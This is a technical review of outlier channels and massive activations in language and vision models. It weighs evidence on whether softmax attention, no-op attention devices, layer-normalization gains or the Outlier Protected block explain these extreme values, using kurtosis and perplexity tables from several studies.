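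The lenient 6% requirement strengthens the result for the massive-activation channels. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, so a massive activation on one or two tokens isn't enough to meet it. Channel 1415 would have counted only if it had also exceeded 6.0 on more than 200 other tokens. It did not do so in enough layers, which means that its values on most tokens are unremarkable. The lenient requirement also makes the other set harder to interpret, because a channel that is large on 6% of tokens need not be large on most of them. Some of the 10 and 25 may therefore not be outlier channels in the full sense.

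The test's fixed threshold can also miss mild outlier channels, and the massive-activation channels could be among them. The median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B is about 0.2, so a channel whose magnitude stayed at 4 would be 20 times the median and still not be counted.

If the ten outlier features of LLaMA2-7B lay in random channels, the chance of any of them coinciding with channel 1415 or 2533 would be about 0.5%. The corresponding chance for LLaMA2-13B is about 1%. Two unrelated phenomena would therefore almost always show the lack of overlap that Sun and colleagues found, but so would two related phenomena that use different channels. The result does count against the idea that a massive activation is just the largest value in an outlier channel, but it comes from two sizes of one model family, which share most of their design and training.

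An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, seem to confirm the separation. They ran LLaMA2-7B on 100 texts of 2,048 tokens and found outliers in the layer outputs only on the starting token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These outliers were in a few fixed channels, including 1415 and 2533. About 95% of the positions with an activation outlier also received an extreme share of attention.

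An and colleagues counted a value as an outlier only if it exceeded 1,000 times the mean magnitude. In a model with 4,096 channels, a channel that is equally large on every token would count only if its values were about 1,300 times as large as those in the other channels, because the channel itself raises the mean. Ordinary outlier channels are far smaller than that. The study therefore gives good evidence about where massive activations occur but almost none about outlier channels. The same limit applies to its conclusion that softmax attention is the root cause of "systematic outliers".

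### Models in which they share a channel

The clearest overlap is in Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qiu and colleagues found values above 1,000 on its first token in channels 1423 and 1806. Channel 1423 also has large values on most other tokens, but they report nothing similar for channel 1806. A model can therefore have one massive activation in an outlier channel and another in a channel that they did not identify as an outlier.

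Only a few of the several thousand channels are of either kind, so an overlap like this is unlikely to arise by chance. One overlap is therefore more informative than the lack of overlap in LLaMA2. But the plot that shows it averages each value over all layers, so we can't tell from it whether channel 1423 is large on ordinary tokens in the same layers where the first token has its massive activation. Qiu and colleagues also chose their four models to illustrate different outlier patterns, so those models are a poor guide to how common overlap is.

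Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models whose massive activations occur only on the starting token, but in GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found the extreme first-token values in channels that are large across all tokens. Both can be right, because a channel's values on the other tokens can be large without reaching 1,000 times the median, the threshold for a massive activation.

Kaul and colleagues also trained their own slightly modified GPT-2 and Llama models and measured the first token separately from the others. The figures for the versions with ordinary softmax and Adam, averaged over layers, are as follows:

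| Model | Channels | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 512 | 314 | 78 | 1,856 | 267 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 768 | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 1,024 | 820 | 162 | 40,196 | 3,801 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,657 | 352 | 56,798 | 7,051 |
| Llama2, 130M | 768 | 435 | 170 | 4,623 | 1,627 |

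Kurtosis here is computed for each token and can't exceed the number of channels, so a few delimiters could not raise the average for the other tokens to 78 or more. Even if every affected token had the highest possible kurtosis, between 15% and 22% of the other tokens would have to be affected. Large values are clearly widespread in these models, and the largest easily pass the threshold of 100 for a massive activation. The table doesn't show which channels are involved, though, so the evidence that the two coincide comes from Kaul and colleagues' plots.

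Kaul and colleagues describe the same general behavior in Llama2-7B. Their description and the direct test can both be true, though they may appear to contradict each other, because the channels that are large across all tokens can differ from those where the first token has its most extreme values.

Massive activations and outliers across all tokens may share a channel in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Llama model. Raman and colleagues found its largest massive activation, about −300, on the first token in channel 788. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that channel 788 of Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the variance in the residual stream, and that this figure comes from content tokens. This suggests that the channel has large values on many tokens besides the first, but a few extreme tokens in the sample could also produce the 32%. Variance is also an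 imperfect test for outlier channels because it measures spread, so it would be zero for a channel with the same large value on every token.

### How the measurement changes the answer

Normalization can make a shared channel look like an ordinary outlier channel. Suppose a channel holds 2,600 on the first token and 9 on every other token, and all the remaining entries are about 0.2. In the residual stream, the channel's value on the first token is nearly 300 times its value on the others. After RMSNorm, and before the gains, the channel holds 64 on the first token and about 37 on the others. Someone who measured only the inputs to the attention projections would see a channel that is large on every token, and the first token would not stand out much.

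A channel with ordinary values on most tokens in the residual stream may have unusual values after normalization, because the normalization layer multiplies the channel by a learned weight, or gain, on every token. Channel 2100 of LLaMA2-13B has a massive activation only on the first token, but Sun and colleagues note that earlier research had found an extreme weight for the same channel in the normalization layers.

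The threshold of 6.0 also suits normalized inputs better than the residual stream, which has no standard scale in a pre-norm model. Multiplying the whole stream by ten would barely change the normalized inputs. Dettmers and colleagues found at most seven outlier channels in the inputs to matrix multiplications in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues applied the same threshold to the residual stream and found up to 25. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the token with the peak activation has a median magnitude of 13.9, so more than half of its channels would exceed the threshold.

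Raman and colleagues' criterion can rule out an overlap in advance, because it requires the values within an outlier channel to have a standard deviation below one third. One value of 300 among 2,048 otherwise equal values gives a standard deviation of about 6.6, so a channel that contains a massive activation fails the criterion unless that activation is removed first. Raman and colleagues removed massive activations for some of their plots. Without that step, a channel like 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B would not count as an outlier channel.

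The comparison also depends on the layer, because either end of the model can have outlier channels but no massive activations to compare them with. Raman and colleagues found that outlier channels first appear after the model's first normalization, before any block has written a massive activation. Near the end, the model cancels its massive activations, but the last layer can still have outlier channels, including those that Macocco and colleagues link to predicting frequent words.

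The choice of tokens can also affect whether a study records massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) recorded the residual stream at the positions of selected words. The largest values in the middle layers were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. This is probably because Llama's tokenizer puts a special start token before the text and Qwen's does not, so a word can occupy the first position in Qwen but not in Llama. If so, the study recorded massive activations in Qwen but missed them in Llama.

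### The outliers in BERT

Researchers disagree about whether BERT's outliers are token-specific or persistent. Bondarenko and colleagues found outliers most often in channel 180, and nearly all the outliers they found fell on separators and punctuation, which makes them token-specific. Kovaleva and colleagues instead selected outlier dimensions by their extreme LayerNorm gains and biases. BERT applies LayerNorm to the residual stream itself, so an extreme bias shifts the channel on all tokens. These dimensions are persistent in that sense, although extreme parameters alone don't prove that the activations are large on most tokens.

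Bondarenko and colleagues treated the outliers they found as the same phenomenon that Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues had reported, because all three sets of outliers occur in a small, fixed set of channels across layers and texts. But massive activations also occur in fixed channels, so this feature can't distinguish them from outlier channels. Qiu and colleagues use the link with special tokens to conclude that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations.

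Short inputs make the problem worse. In an input of 40 tokens with two separators and two full stops, a channel that is large on only those four tokens is large on 10% of the input. It therefore meets the 6% requirement for an outlier feature, even though its values depend entirely on the type of token. In a text of 4,096 tokens, four such tokens would be only 0.1%. Some of BERT's channels may fall into both categories only because the inputs were short.

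### Columns without massive activations

The two are more clearly separate in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Sun and colleagues examined three versions of ViT-L. CLIP and DINOv2 have fewer than four massive activations per image, in fixed channels but on patches that change from image to image. MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, has no massive activations, but its channel 927 is large on every token. The three models differ mainly in their training, so that probably explains the difference.

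Research on image generators uses "massive activations" for what would count as outlier channels in a language model. According to *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), earlier work found them in fixed channels across all the spatial tokens of an image. Their size depends mainly on the time step, an input that indicates how much noise remains in the image, and hardly at all on the text prompt. The time step is the same for every token, so in these models a channel's values can be large because of something that affects all tokens alike.

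### From location to cause

The two could have the same cause even if they occur in different channels. One pressure during training could lead an early feed-forward block to write a huge value on the first token in one channel, and lead other blocks to build up large values across all tokens in another.

Massive activations and outlier channels can occur in the same channel without having the same cause. The weights that write to a channel are the same for every token, and Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models act on the outlier channels. If training enlarged these weights for a reason unrelated to attention, a token that strongly activated a transformer block would tend to receive its largest value in an outlier channel. A massive activation could then form in that channel even though the two had different causes.

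MAE ViT-L has an outlier channel without massive activations, as do the language models GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, so outlier channels don't need massive activations. None of these studies documents the reverse, a model with massive activations and no outlier channels. The two could therefore still share a cause, with massive activations also needing something more.

Comparing the channels across several training runs would be more informative than comparing them in one. The largest channels in Pythia-410M changed with the random seed, so a channel's number has no meaning in itself. But if the same training recipe repeatedly put massive activations inside outlier channels, chance could not explain the overlap, and the two would have to be connected in some way.

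## Do outlier channels disappear when attention has another way to do nothing?

Outlier channels mostly do not disappear. Several devices give attention heads an explicit way to contribute nothing, and these usually shrink or remove massive activations. But outlier channels have survived in models with such devices, and even in a model without softmax attention. Early experiments suggested that one remedy could remove outliers of every kind, but their measures mostly reflected large values on a few tokens.

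### Four ways to contribute nothing

The simplest device adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, write the result as a weight for each real token $j$ and a weight for an extra "null" state:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{1+\sum_{k\le t}\exp(s_{tk})}, \qquad a_{t,\varnothing} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\le t}\exp(s_{tk})}$$

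The 1 works like an additional token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. When the real tokens' scores are all far below 0, this null state gets nearly all the weight and the head outputs almost nothing. With 1,000 visible tokens, each needs a score of about −11.5 for the null state to receive 99% of the weight. Ordinary softmax needed the same gap in the earlier calculation. The scores therefore still have to cover a wide range, but no real token has to serve as the reference point.

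A learnable sink replaces the 1 with a number that each head learns:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{k\le t}\exp(s_{tk})}$$

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use this device. Setting $b=0$ is the same as adding 1 to the softmax denominator. With $b=11.5$, the null state receives 99% of the weight even if 1,000 real tokens all have scores of 0, so the head can do nothing by default. The explicit biases that removed massive activations from GPT-2 were more flexible, because their extra score depended on the query and their extra value vector could be nonzero.

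Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two other devices. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta\ge 1,\; \gamma\le 0$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which should stop outliers from growing further.

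Their other device is an output gate, which can scale a head's output down almost to zero:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x)) \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)V$$

Here $G$ is a small network that computes one number for each head and token. A single linear layer is enough and adds less than 0.009% to the size of BERT-base.

### The results on BERT, OPT and ViT

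Bondarenko and colleagues trained three small models: BERT-base, the left-to-right language model OPT-125m, and the image classifier ViT-S/16. They trained each model with ordinary softmax and with each of their devices. They trained every version twice and reported averages. The last two columns give perplexity for BERT and OPT, and accuracy for ViT.

| Model | Attention | Largest value | Kurtosis | Full precision | 8-bit |
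|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 735 | 3,076 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 80 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Output gate | 39.2 | 201 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m | Ordinary | 340 | 1,778 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125m | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 19,728 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125m | Output gate | 8.7 | 18.9 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | 359 | 1,018 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
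| ViT-S/16 | Clipped softmax | 73.7 | 22.9 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
| ViT-S/16 | Output gate | 79.8 | 19.9 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

In five of the six modified models, the largest value and the kurtosis both fell steeply, and the model worked almost as well in 8 bits as at full precision. Because the change was to the attention mechanism, this is good evidence that attention caused most of the outliers. The results also cover three quite different kinds of model, so the no-op account applies well beyond BERT.

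Gates also reduced outliers in larger OPT models, though less completely. At 1.3 billion parameters, the gate lowered the largest value from 428 to 67 and the kurtosis from 2,756 to 444. But 8-bit arithmetic still raised the gated model's perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95.

The results for clipped softmax suggest that outliers shrink when a head can spread its attention evenly and still output zero. The BERT models read at most 128 tokens at a time, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each about 0.8%. With $\gamma=-0.03$, clipping sets all of these weights to zero, so the head outputs zero. With $\gamma=-0.003$, the cutoff is only 0.3%, so the weights stay above zero. The largest activation was 20 with $\gamma=-0.03$ but 688 with $\gamma=-0.003$, close to the 735 of ordinary softmax.

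The weaker clipping still let a head give selected tokens exactly zero weight, which should have helped if exact zeros were all that mattered. The benefit therefore seems to come from switching off the whole head. The need to do so might also explain the poor result for OPT, which Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain. In a left-to-right model, a token near the start sees few others, so evenly spread weights can be too large to clip.

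### Single tokens or whole channels?

The measures in these experiments don't directly separate massive activations from outlier channels. Bondarenko and colleagues measured the outputs of the attention layers. Their kurtosis differs from both versions of kurtosis described earlier because it pools all the entries of a layer's output, across tokens and channels, and is then averaged over layers. The largest value can't separate the two kinds of outlier either.

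The pooled kurtosis is still large enough to show that, in at least some layers, the largest values are concentrated on a minority of tokens. BERT-base and OPT-125m each have 768 channels. A channel that is equally large on every token makes up 1/768 of the entries, so it can't push pooled kurtosis above about 768. The ordinary models had kurtosis values of 3,076 and 1,778, both above that limit. The BERT result agrees with the finding that more than 97% of its outliers fell on separators and punctuation.

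Low kurtosis after the change doesn't show that outlier channels are absent. If 767 of 768 channels have normally distributed values and the other is fixed at 11.5 standard deviations above their mean on every token, the pooled kurtosis is about 19. OPT-125m with gates has the same kurtosis, the lowest in the table, so it could still have a moderate outlier channel.

When OPT was trained with clipped softmax, its kurtosis rose elevenfold while its largest value fell. The new kurtosis, 19,728, is about 26 times what a single channel could produce if it were equally large on every token, so the remaining extremes must also be largely token-specific. The two training runs differed a lot, but here clipped softmax gave attention a way to do nothing and still failed to remove token-specific outliers, the kind that the no-op account explains best.

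Luo and colleagues extend the no-op argument to an architecture in which each layer reads a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs, with a second softmax that makes those weights sum to one. When they converted Llama-3.2-1B to this design, the kurtosis rose from around 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers. In three converted models, they added null states to both the attention softmax and the layer-mixing softmax, and gave less weight to layers whose heads used the null state heavily. This reduced the kurtosis by 96% and the largest value by 82% on average.

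The softmax over layers operates at every token, so a need to do nothing there could in principle produce large values on every token. Luo and colleagues too reported only the overall maximum and an average kurtosis, so they did not test this.

### Outlier channels without massive activations

Qiu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that outlier channels can remain when attention has another way to do nothing. They ran the same texts through several open models and plotted activations by token and channel. GPT-OSS, which has learnable sinks, had no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but some of its channels were still large on all tokens.

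Qwen3-Next, which has output gates, had weaker sinks than the other models. Its largest activation was only 38.5, so by the usual definition it has no massive activations. It still has an outlier channel, 1572, which was consistently larger than every other channel across tokens.

Qiu and colleagues averaged the activations in these plots over all layers and sorted the channels by size. Sorting puts the largest channels side by side in any model, even one without outlier channels, so the size of the gap between them and the rest matters. The plots suggest a clear gap, but the paper gives no typical value for channel 1572 on ordinary tokens. The averaging can't make a massive activation on one token look like an outlier channel, because it combines values across layers, not tokens.

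GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next also differ from the other models in data, size and design. For example, most layers of Qwen3-Next use linear attention. Comparing them with Qwen3-235B-A22B therefore can't show how much a learnable sink or a gate changes outlier channels. But one model with both a working sink or gate and an outlier channel is enough to contradict the claim that outlier channels arise only because attention heads lack a way to do nothing.

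The no-op account could still explain the remaining outlier channels if the devices are imperfect. A sigmoid gate never closes completely, and Qwen3-Next still has weak sinks. This explanation works less well for GPT-OSS, which still has outlier channels but has neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens. The absence of those sinks and massive activations suggests that its heads no longer need a token to absorb unused attention.

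### Matched models with and without softmax

Qiu and colleagues also trained their own models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. They kept the learning rate the same and adjusted the width of the feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters equal. Some of these models used linear attention, which replaces the comparison of each token with all earlier ones by a running memory. In its basic form,

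$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the memory after token $t$ and $F_t$ controls how much of the old memory the model keeps. No softmax forces a set of weights to sum to one, and a head outputs almost nothing if its query $q_t$ matches nothing in the memory.

| Attention | Largest activation | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
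| Softmax with output gates | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Linear | 510 | 1.933 |
| Three parts linear to one part softmax | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Same mixture with output gates | 1,100 | 1.921 |

This controlled comparison supports the no-op account for massive activations. Output gates and linear attention both lowered the largest activation, and the linear-attention model had the lowest peak. Qiu and colleagues report that this model had no massive activations but still had outlier channels. Softmax preventing attention from doing nothing can't have caused those channels, because the model's attention doesn't use softmax.

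The evidence is weaker on whether softmax makes outlier channels larger. The table gives only each model's largest activation, which in the softmax model probably belongs to a sink token, so the fall from 6,000 to 510 doesn't show what happened to ordinary tokens. Softmax could enlarge outlier channels without being necessary for them. Adding a gate after each normalization layer lowered the linear model's peak further, from 510 to 110, which suggests that normalization also matters.

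The peak of 2,800 with gated softmax is surprisingly high. In the Llama-style models of Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu, a gate that depended on the token's current row reduced the peak to 186. The two groups used different training recipes, and the remaining large values may also be of a different kind. Qiu and colleagues say their gated models have mainly outlier channels. In a larger gated model with 24.6 billion parameters, channel 304 was large on every token, and the largest activation was 1,960. If that peak was in channel 304, outlier channels can reach a size more typical of massive activations.

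Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately from the others and found that adding 1 to the softmax denominator removed the attention sinks but not the large values on other tokens. This supports the same conclusion without relying on averaged plots.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also compared the two types of attention in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, following a linear-attention model with 1.3 billion parameters and the softmax model Qwen3-1.7B through training. The linear model had lower kurtosis overall, but the models also differ in size and design, so this comparison is much less controlled.

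Dong and colleagues found that large values moved between channels early in training and later settled into a few "hot channels". These resemble outlier channels, but the researchers mainly use "persistent" to describe channels that stay large from one training step to the next. A channel could stay large in this sense even if only the same few tokens had large values in it each time.

The linear model also had extreme values inside its gates. A gate needed an input of around −120 to erase the model's memory and a large positive input to keep it. Removing softmax therefore doesn't remove every reason for extreme values, because a gate that has to close almost completely can also require them. But these values arise inside the attention block, so they don't by themselves explain outlier channels in the residual stream.

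### Massive activations follow the softmax layers

Hybrid models mix softmax attention layers with layers that use linear attention or a related mechanism, so researchers can check whether large values appear where the softmax layers are. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* tracked the largest value on the main sink token in five kinds of hybrid, each at two sizes. In models where one layer in twelve uses softmax attention, this value peaked immediately before a softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases.

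In training experiments, 24-layer models with 340 million parameters had a single softmax layer, placed 4th, 12th or 20th. The peak moved with that layer each time, though it was weak when the layer was 4th. In the model with softmax at layer 12, adding output gates to that layer greatly reduced the peak but left a small one. Removing the gates from the linear layers made the peak only moderately larger.

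The study selected one token by the attention it received and tracked the largest value in that token's row, so it measured massive activations. It did not test whether outlier channels also depend on the softmax layers.

The study's measurements on ordinary tokens still provide a hint. In Nemotron-H-56B, which combines softmax attention with Mamba-2 layers, the study recorded the largest value on each of three tokens in the layers between softmax layers and compared that value with the weaker of the two neighboring peaks on the same token.

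| Token | Average largest value between softmax layers | Share of the weaker neighboring peak |
|---|---|---|
| Main sink | 343 | 73% |
| Ordinary token near position 8 | 131 | 92% |
| Ordinary token near position 64 | 96 | 95% |

The ordinary tokens also have large values, and these change much less between softmax layers than the sink's value does. We would expect this if the model had outlier channels that didn't depend on softmax attention. But the large values could be in different channels on different tokens, and the study gives no median to compare them with. In the gated model Qwen3.5-35B, the corresponding values were about 20 on the sink and below 2 on both ordinary tokens. Without the median, even these smaller values don't rule out an outlier channel.

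### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba has no attention layers. It carries a fixed-size state from token to token, and a number $\Delta$, computed for each token, controls how strongly that token changes the state. When $\Delta$ is close to zero, the state barely changes. Another gate can suppress the block's output, so a Mamba block has direct ways to do nothing.

In *Mamba-PTQ*, Pierro and Abreu (2024) still found outlier channels in Mamba models. Fewer than 1% of the channels were outliers in the inputs to three of the main linear layers. The outliers in the first of these layers were mostly consistent through the network, while those in the other two showed no regular pattern. The models depended on the outlier channels, since setting them to zero reduced average accuracy by 12.61% in the smallest model and 17.49% in the model with 2.8 billion parameters.

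But Pierro and Abreu counted a channel as an outlier if its largest absolute value was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean, so a single token could qualify a channel. Setting the whole channel to zero doesn't show whether the outlier was a massive activation on one token or large values across all tokens, because it removes both.

A measure based on averages would be more informative. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* counts a channel as an outlier if its average absolute value is more than six times the average for all inputs to the layer. In a normalized row of 4,096 entries, no value can exceed 64 before the gains are applied, so one extreme token in a text of 1,000 tokens could add at most 0.064 to a channel's average, far too little to make an ordinary channel qualify.

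A few tokens could plausibly have produced Mamba's outliers, because Mamba also treats the first token specially. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found that $\Delta$ was disproportionately large on the start token and on line breaks, a pattern they call a "state sink". *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the computation in Falcon-Mamba-7B as an equivalent table of attention between tokens. The first token received the largest share of attention, and its share grew in deeper layers.

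Sinks can therefore form without softmax. This is a problem for the no-op account if it claims that the sum-to-one constraint is necessary for sinks, but not if it treats the constraint as a common cause in transformers. Neither study tested whether the same channels were large on most tokens.

Jiang and Zhang compared the units whose $\Delta$ responded to the start token with those selected by four other measures, one of them based on unusually large activations. For each measure, they divided the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was only 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Most units with large activations were therefore not among those that responded to the start token, which makes it less likely that the state sink alone explains Mamba's outliers.

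## Does layer normalization cause outlier channels?

Layer normalization probably contributes to outlier channels, but not through its gains, the learned multipliers it applies to each channel. Early studies attributed the outliers to the gains, but outliers also form without them, and in one recent model the gain on the outlier channel makes it smaller. Another claim is that normalizing each block's input causes the outliers, regardless of the gains. Models without this step have far smaller outliers, but they also differ from ordinary models in other ways, and those differences accounted for most of the drop in a small-scale test.

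### The learned gains

The argument that LayerNorm's gains cause outlier channels began with BERT, where LayerNorm acts on the residual stream itself. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for channels with extreme LayerNorm gains and biases and found two in BERT-base, channels 308 and 381. In their sample of Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these channels. They therefore fit the full definition of outlier channels, unlike the large values that Bondarenko and colleagues found on punctuation.

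BERT also depends on these parameters. When Kovaleva and colleagues set the gains and biases of both channels to zero in all 12 layers, which changes only 48 numbers, the prediction loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random channels raised it to 2.31. They also trained a smaller BERT and saved its parameters every 2,000 steps. Some gains and biases began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall. This timing doesn't show whether the gains created the large values or amplified values that were already there.

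Wei, Zhang and colleagues found in *Outlier Suppression* (2022) that BERT's layer normalization gains were largest in the same channels as the outliers. Removing the gain made the outliers milder but did not eliminate them. In BERT, then, the gain amplifies the outliers, but something else produces at least part of their large values.

The gain has less direct influence in pre-norm models, where it can't add a large value to the residual stream. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar dependence on a few channels in GPT-2, a pre-norm model, but there they had to disable weights in the last feed-forward matrix, whose output is added to the stream. The gain is also redundant in these models because a matrix multiplication follows it, so multiplying a channel by 3 has the same effect as tripling the weights applied to it. Gains can affect training, but not what the network is able to compute.

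Raman and colleagues nevertheless traced channel-wise outliers in Llama and GPT-2 models to the normalization gains. Because these outliers first appear after a normalization, the researchers tested its two steps separately, using inputs from which they had removed massive activations. Dividing each row by its size added no outlier channels, while multiplying by the gains added many. Replacing the gains of the affected channels with the average gain or with zero reduced the number of outlier channels.

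In an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, researchers replaced unusual normalization gains with the average gain and compared the effect on perplexity with that of replacing the same number of random gains. The unmodified model's perplexity was 7.83.

| Gains replaced | Perplexity, unusual gains | Perplexity, random gains |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 standard deviations from the mean | 8.35 | 7.83 |
| More than 4 standard deviations | 11.42 | 7.91 |
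| More than 2 standard deviations | 61.95 | 8.04 |

The trained model relies on its unusual gains. But this experiment changes the gains after the other weights have adapted to them, so it can't show whether a model trained without gains would have had outliers.

Raman and colleagues counted these outliers in the output of the normalization layer, which is the input to the attention block. Their result explains why a channel can be large there without being large in the residual stream, but not why some channels are large in the residual stream. They also found outlier channels in the queries and keys that were absent from the blocks' inputs, and attributed them to about 1% of the rows of the weight matrices. Even inside a block, then, gains are only one source of outliers.

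He et al. ran the most direct test by training models without gains. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm with every gain fixed at 1, in models with about 130 million parameters. Outliers formed with all three, and the gain-free version had the highest kurtosis. They report that kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude during training, but kurtosis can only range from 1 to 768 in a model of this width, so that figure can't refer to kurtosis itself. Outliers also formed when LayerNorm acted on the residual stream, as in BERT. He et al. note that Elhage et al. had earlier found the same in a similar comparison.

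Gains can even shrink an outlier. Qiu and colleagues found that most gains in their experimental 24.6-billion-parameter Qwen model are close to 1, but those on channel 304, an outlier channel, are far from 1 in every layer, and the smallest is 0.004. Each row has 2,048 entries, so RMSNorm limits every entry to about 45 before the gain is applied. A gain of 0.004 reduces even that maximum to 0.18, so the block receives almost nothing from the largest channel in the stream.

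In a variant of this model with a learned gate after each normalization layer, channel 304 no longer stood out in the same way, and the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73. The tiny gains seem to be a response to the outlier, since both disappeared in this variant.

The results from Qwen and Llama are compatible because they describe large values in different places. A search after normalization finds channels that the gains enlarge, but it would miss channel 304 in a layer where its gain is 0.004, even though that channel is large in the residual stream. Most evidence for the gain hypothesis comes from searches after normalization, or from BERT, where the output of normalization is the residual stream.

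Per-channel gains alone can't explain outlier channels, because the outliers also appear in models without gains. Gains may still matter in combination with something else. Kaul and colleagues found that per-channel gains brought outliers back in models trained with a modified optimizer that otherwise prevented them.

### The Outlier Protected block

If the gains aren't to blame, the act of normalizing might be. The obvious test is to train a transformer without normalization, but such a model usually learns more slowly or becomes unstable. A comparison with an ordinary model would then mix the effect of normalization with the effect of worse training. He and colleagues therefore designed a block that does without normalization of its inputs and still trains as well. They call it the Outlier Protected block:

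$$\hat X = X + \beta\,\mathrm{Attn}(X), \qquad X_{\mathrm{out}} = \hat X + \beta\,\mathrm{FF}(\alpha \hat X)$$

Here $\beta$ is a number below 1, roughly one over the square root of the model's depth. In an ordinary pre-norm model, the residual stream grows as blocks add to it, while normalization keeps the input to each block at a standard size, so each new update becomes smaller relative to the stream. Multiplying the updates by $\beta$ replaces this side effect of pre-norm by shrinking them directly. The optional factor $\alpha$ keeps the input to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function at a suitable size.

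The other replacement concerns attention. He and colleagues measure how widely a head spreads its attention by the entropy of its weights,

$$-\sum_j a_{tj}\log a_{tj},$$

which falls to zero when one token receives all the weight. Training can fail if many heads collapse in this way. Pre-norm helps to prevent this because heads compute their queries and keys from normalized rows. The new block instead normalizes the queries and keys themselves, a technique called QK-Norm. With gains of 1 and 64 dimensions per head, this keeps every attention score between −8 and 8.

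The model needed the entropy control to match the pre-norm model's perplexity. Without it, a 320-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 16.6, and training failed unless the software used a numerically safer way of computing attention. At a lower learning rate, the model was stable but reached only 17.4. With QK-Norm, it reached 16.2, the same as the pre-norm model. Results were also similar at other sizes, with perplexities of 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters and 13.9 for both models at 1.2 billion.

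The outliers were much smaller with the new block. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, the kurtosis of one early layer peaked above 1,000, out of a possible 2,048. In the model with the new block, kurtosis reached about 20 at most. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600 with pre-norm but stayed under 10 with the new block, at nearly the same loss. If a single channel accounts for most of the kurtosis, it holds about 38% of the total squared size of the activations at a kurtosis of 600, and about 5% at 10.

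We can't tell from this pooled kurtosis which kind of outlier disappeared at 7 billion parameters. In texts of 4,096 tokens, a kurtosis of 600 could come from either a channel about 50 times as large as the others on every token or a single entry about 3,200 times the ordinary size on the first token. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is well over 3,200 times the ordinary size.

### What the block changes besides normalization

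The Outlier Protected block removes the pre-norm block's normalization, makes smaller updates and adds QK-Norm. He and colleagues separated the effects of these changes in models with 130 million parameters. The table gives the highest kurtosis during training at the input to the second layer, averaged over three runs. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Cumulative change | Peak kurtosis | Standard deviation |
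|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm with RMSNorm | 131.8 | 21.2 |
| Scale down the updates | 46.4 | 14.0 |
| Add QK-Norm | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Remove normalization before the feed-forward block | 11.8 | 8.0 |
| Remove it before the queries and keys | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Remove it before the values (Outlier Protected block) | 4.3 | 1.5 |

Most of the reduction in kurtosis comes before any normalization layers are removed. Smaller updates and QK-Norm together cut it by a factor of ten, and removing all the original normalization layers then cuts it by another factor of three. These shares could depend on the order of the steps, but another model in the same set also suggests that normalization isn't the main factor. That model had scaled-down updates, no QK-Norm, and normalization only before the queries and keys. Its kurtosis was 64.0, compared with 46.4 for the model that kept all its normalization layers.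 The three runs varied too much for the increase to be meaningful, but there is no sign of the fall we would expect if normalization were the main cause.

The large effect of QK-Norm suggests that attention may also play a role. He and colleagues point out that a head that does nothing by giving all its weight to one token has almost no entropy, so a method that controls entropy, such as QK-Norm, also makes this kind of no-op harder. The drop in kurtosis from 46.4 to 12.7 could therefore come partly from smaller massive activations. These models read only 128 tokens at a time, so a large value on the first token strongly affects the pooled kurtosis.

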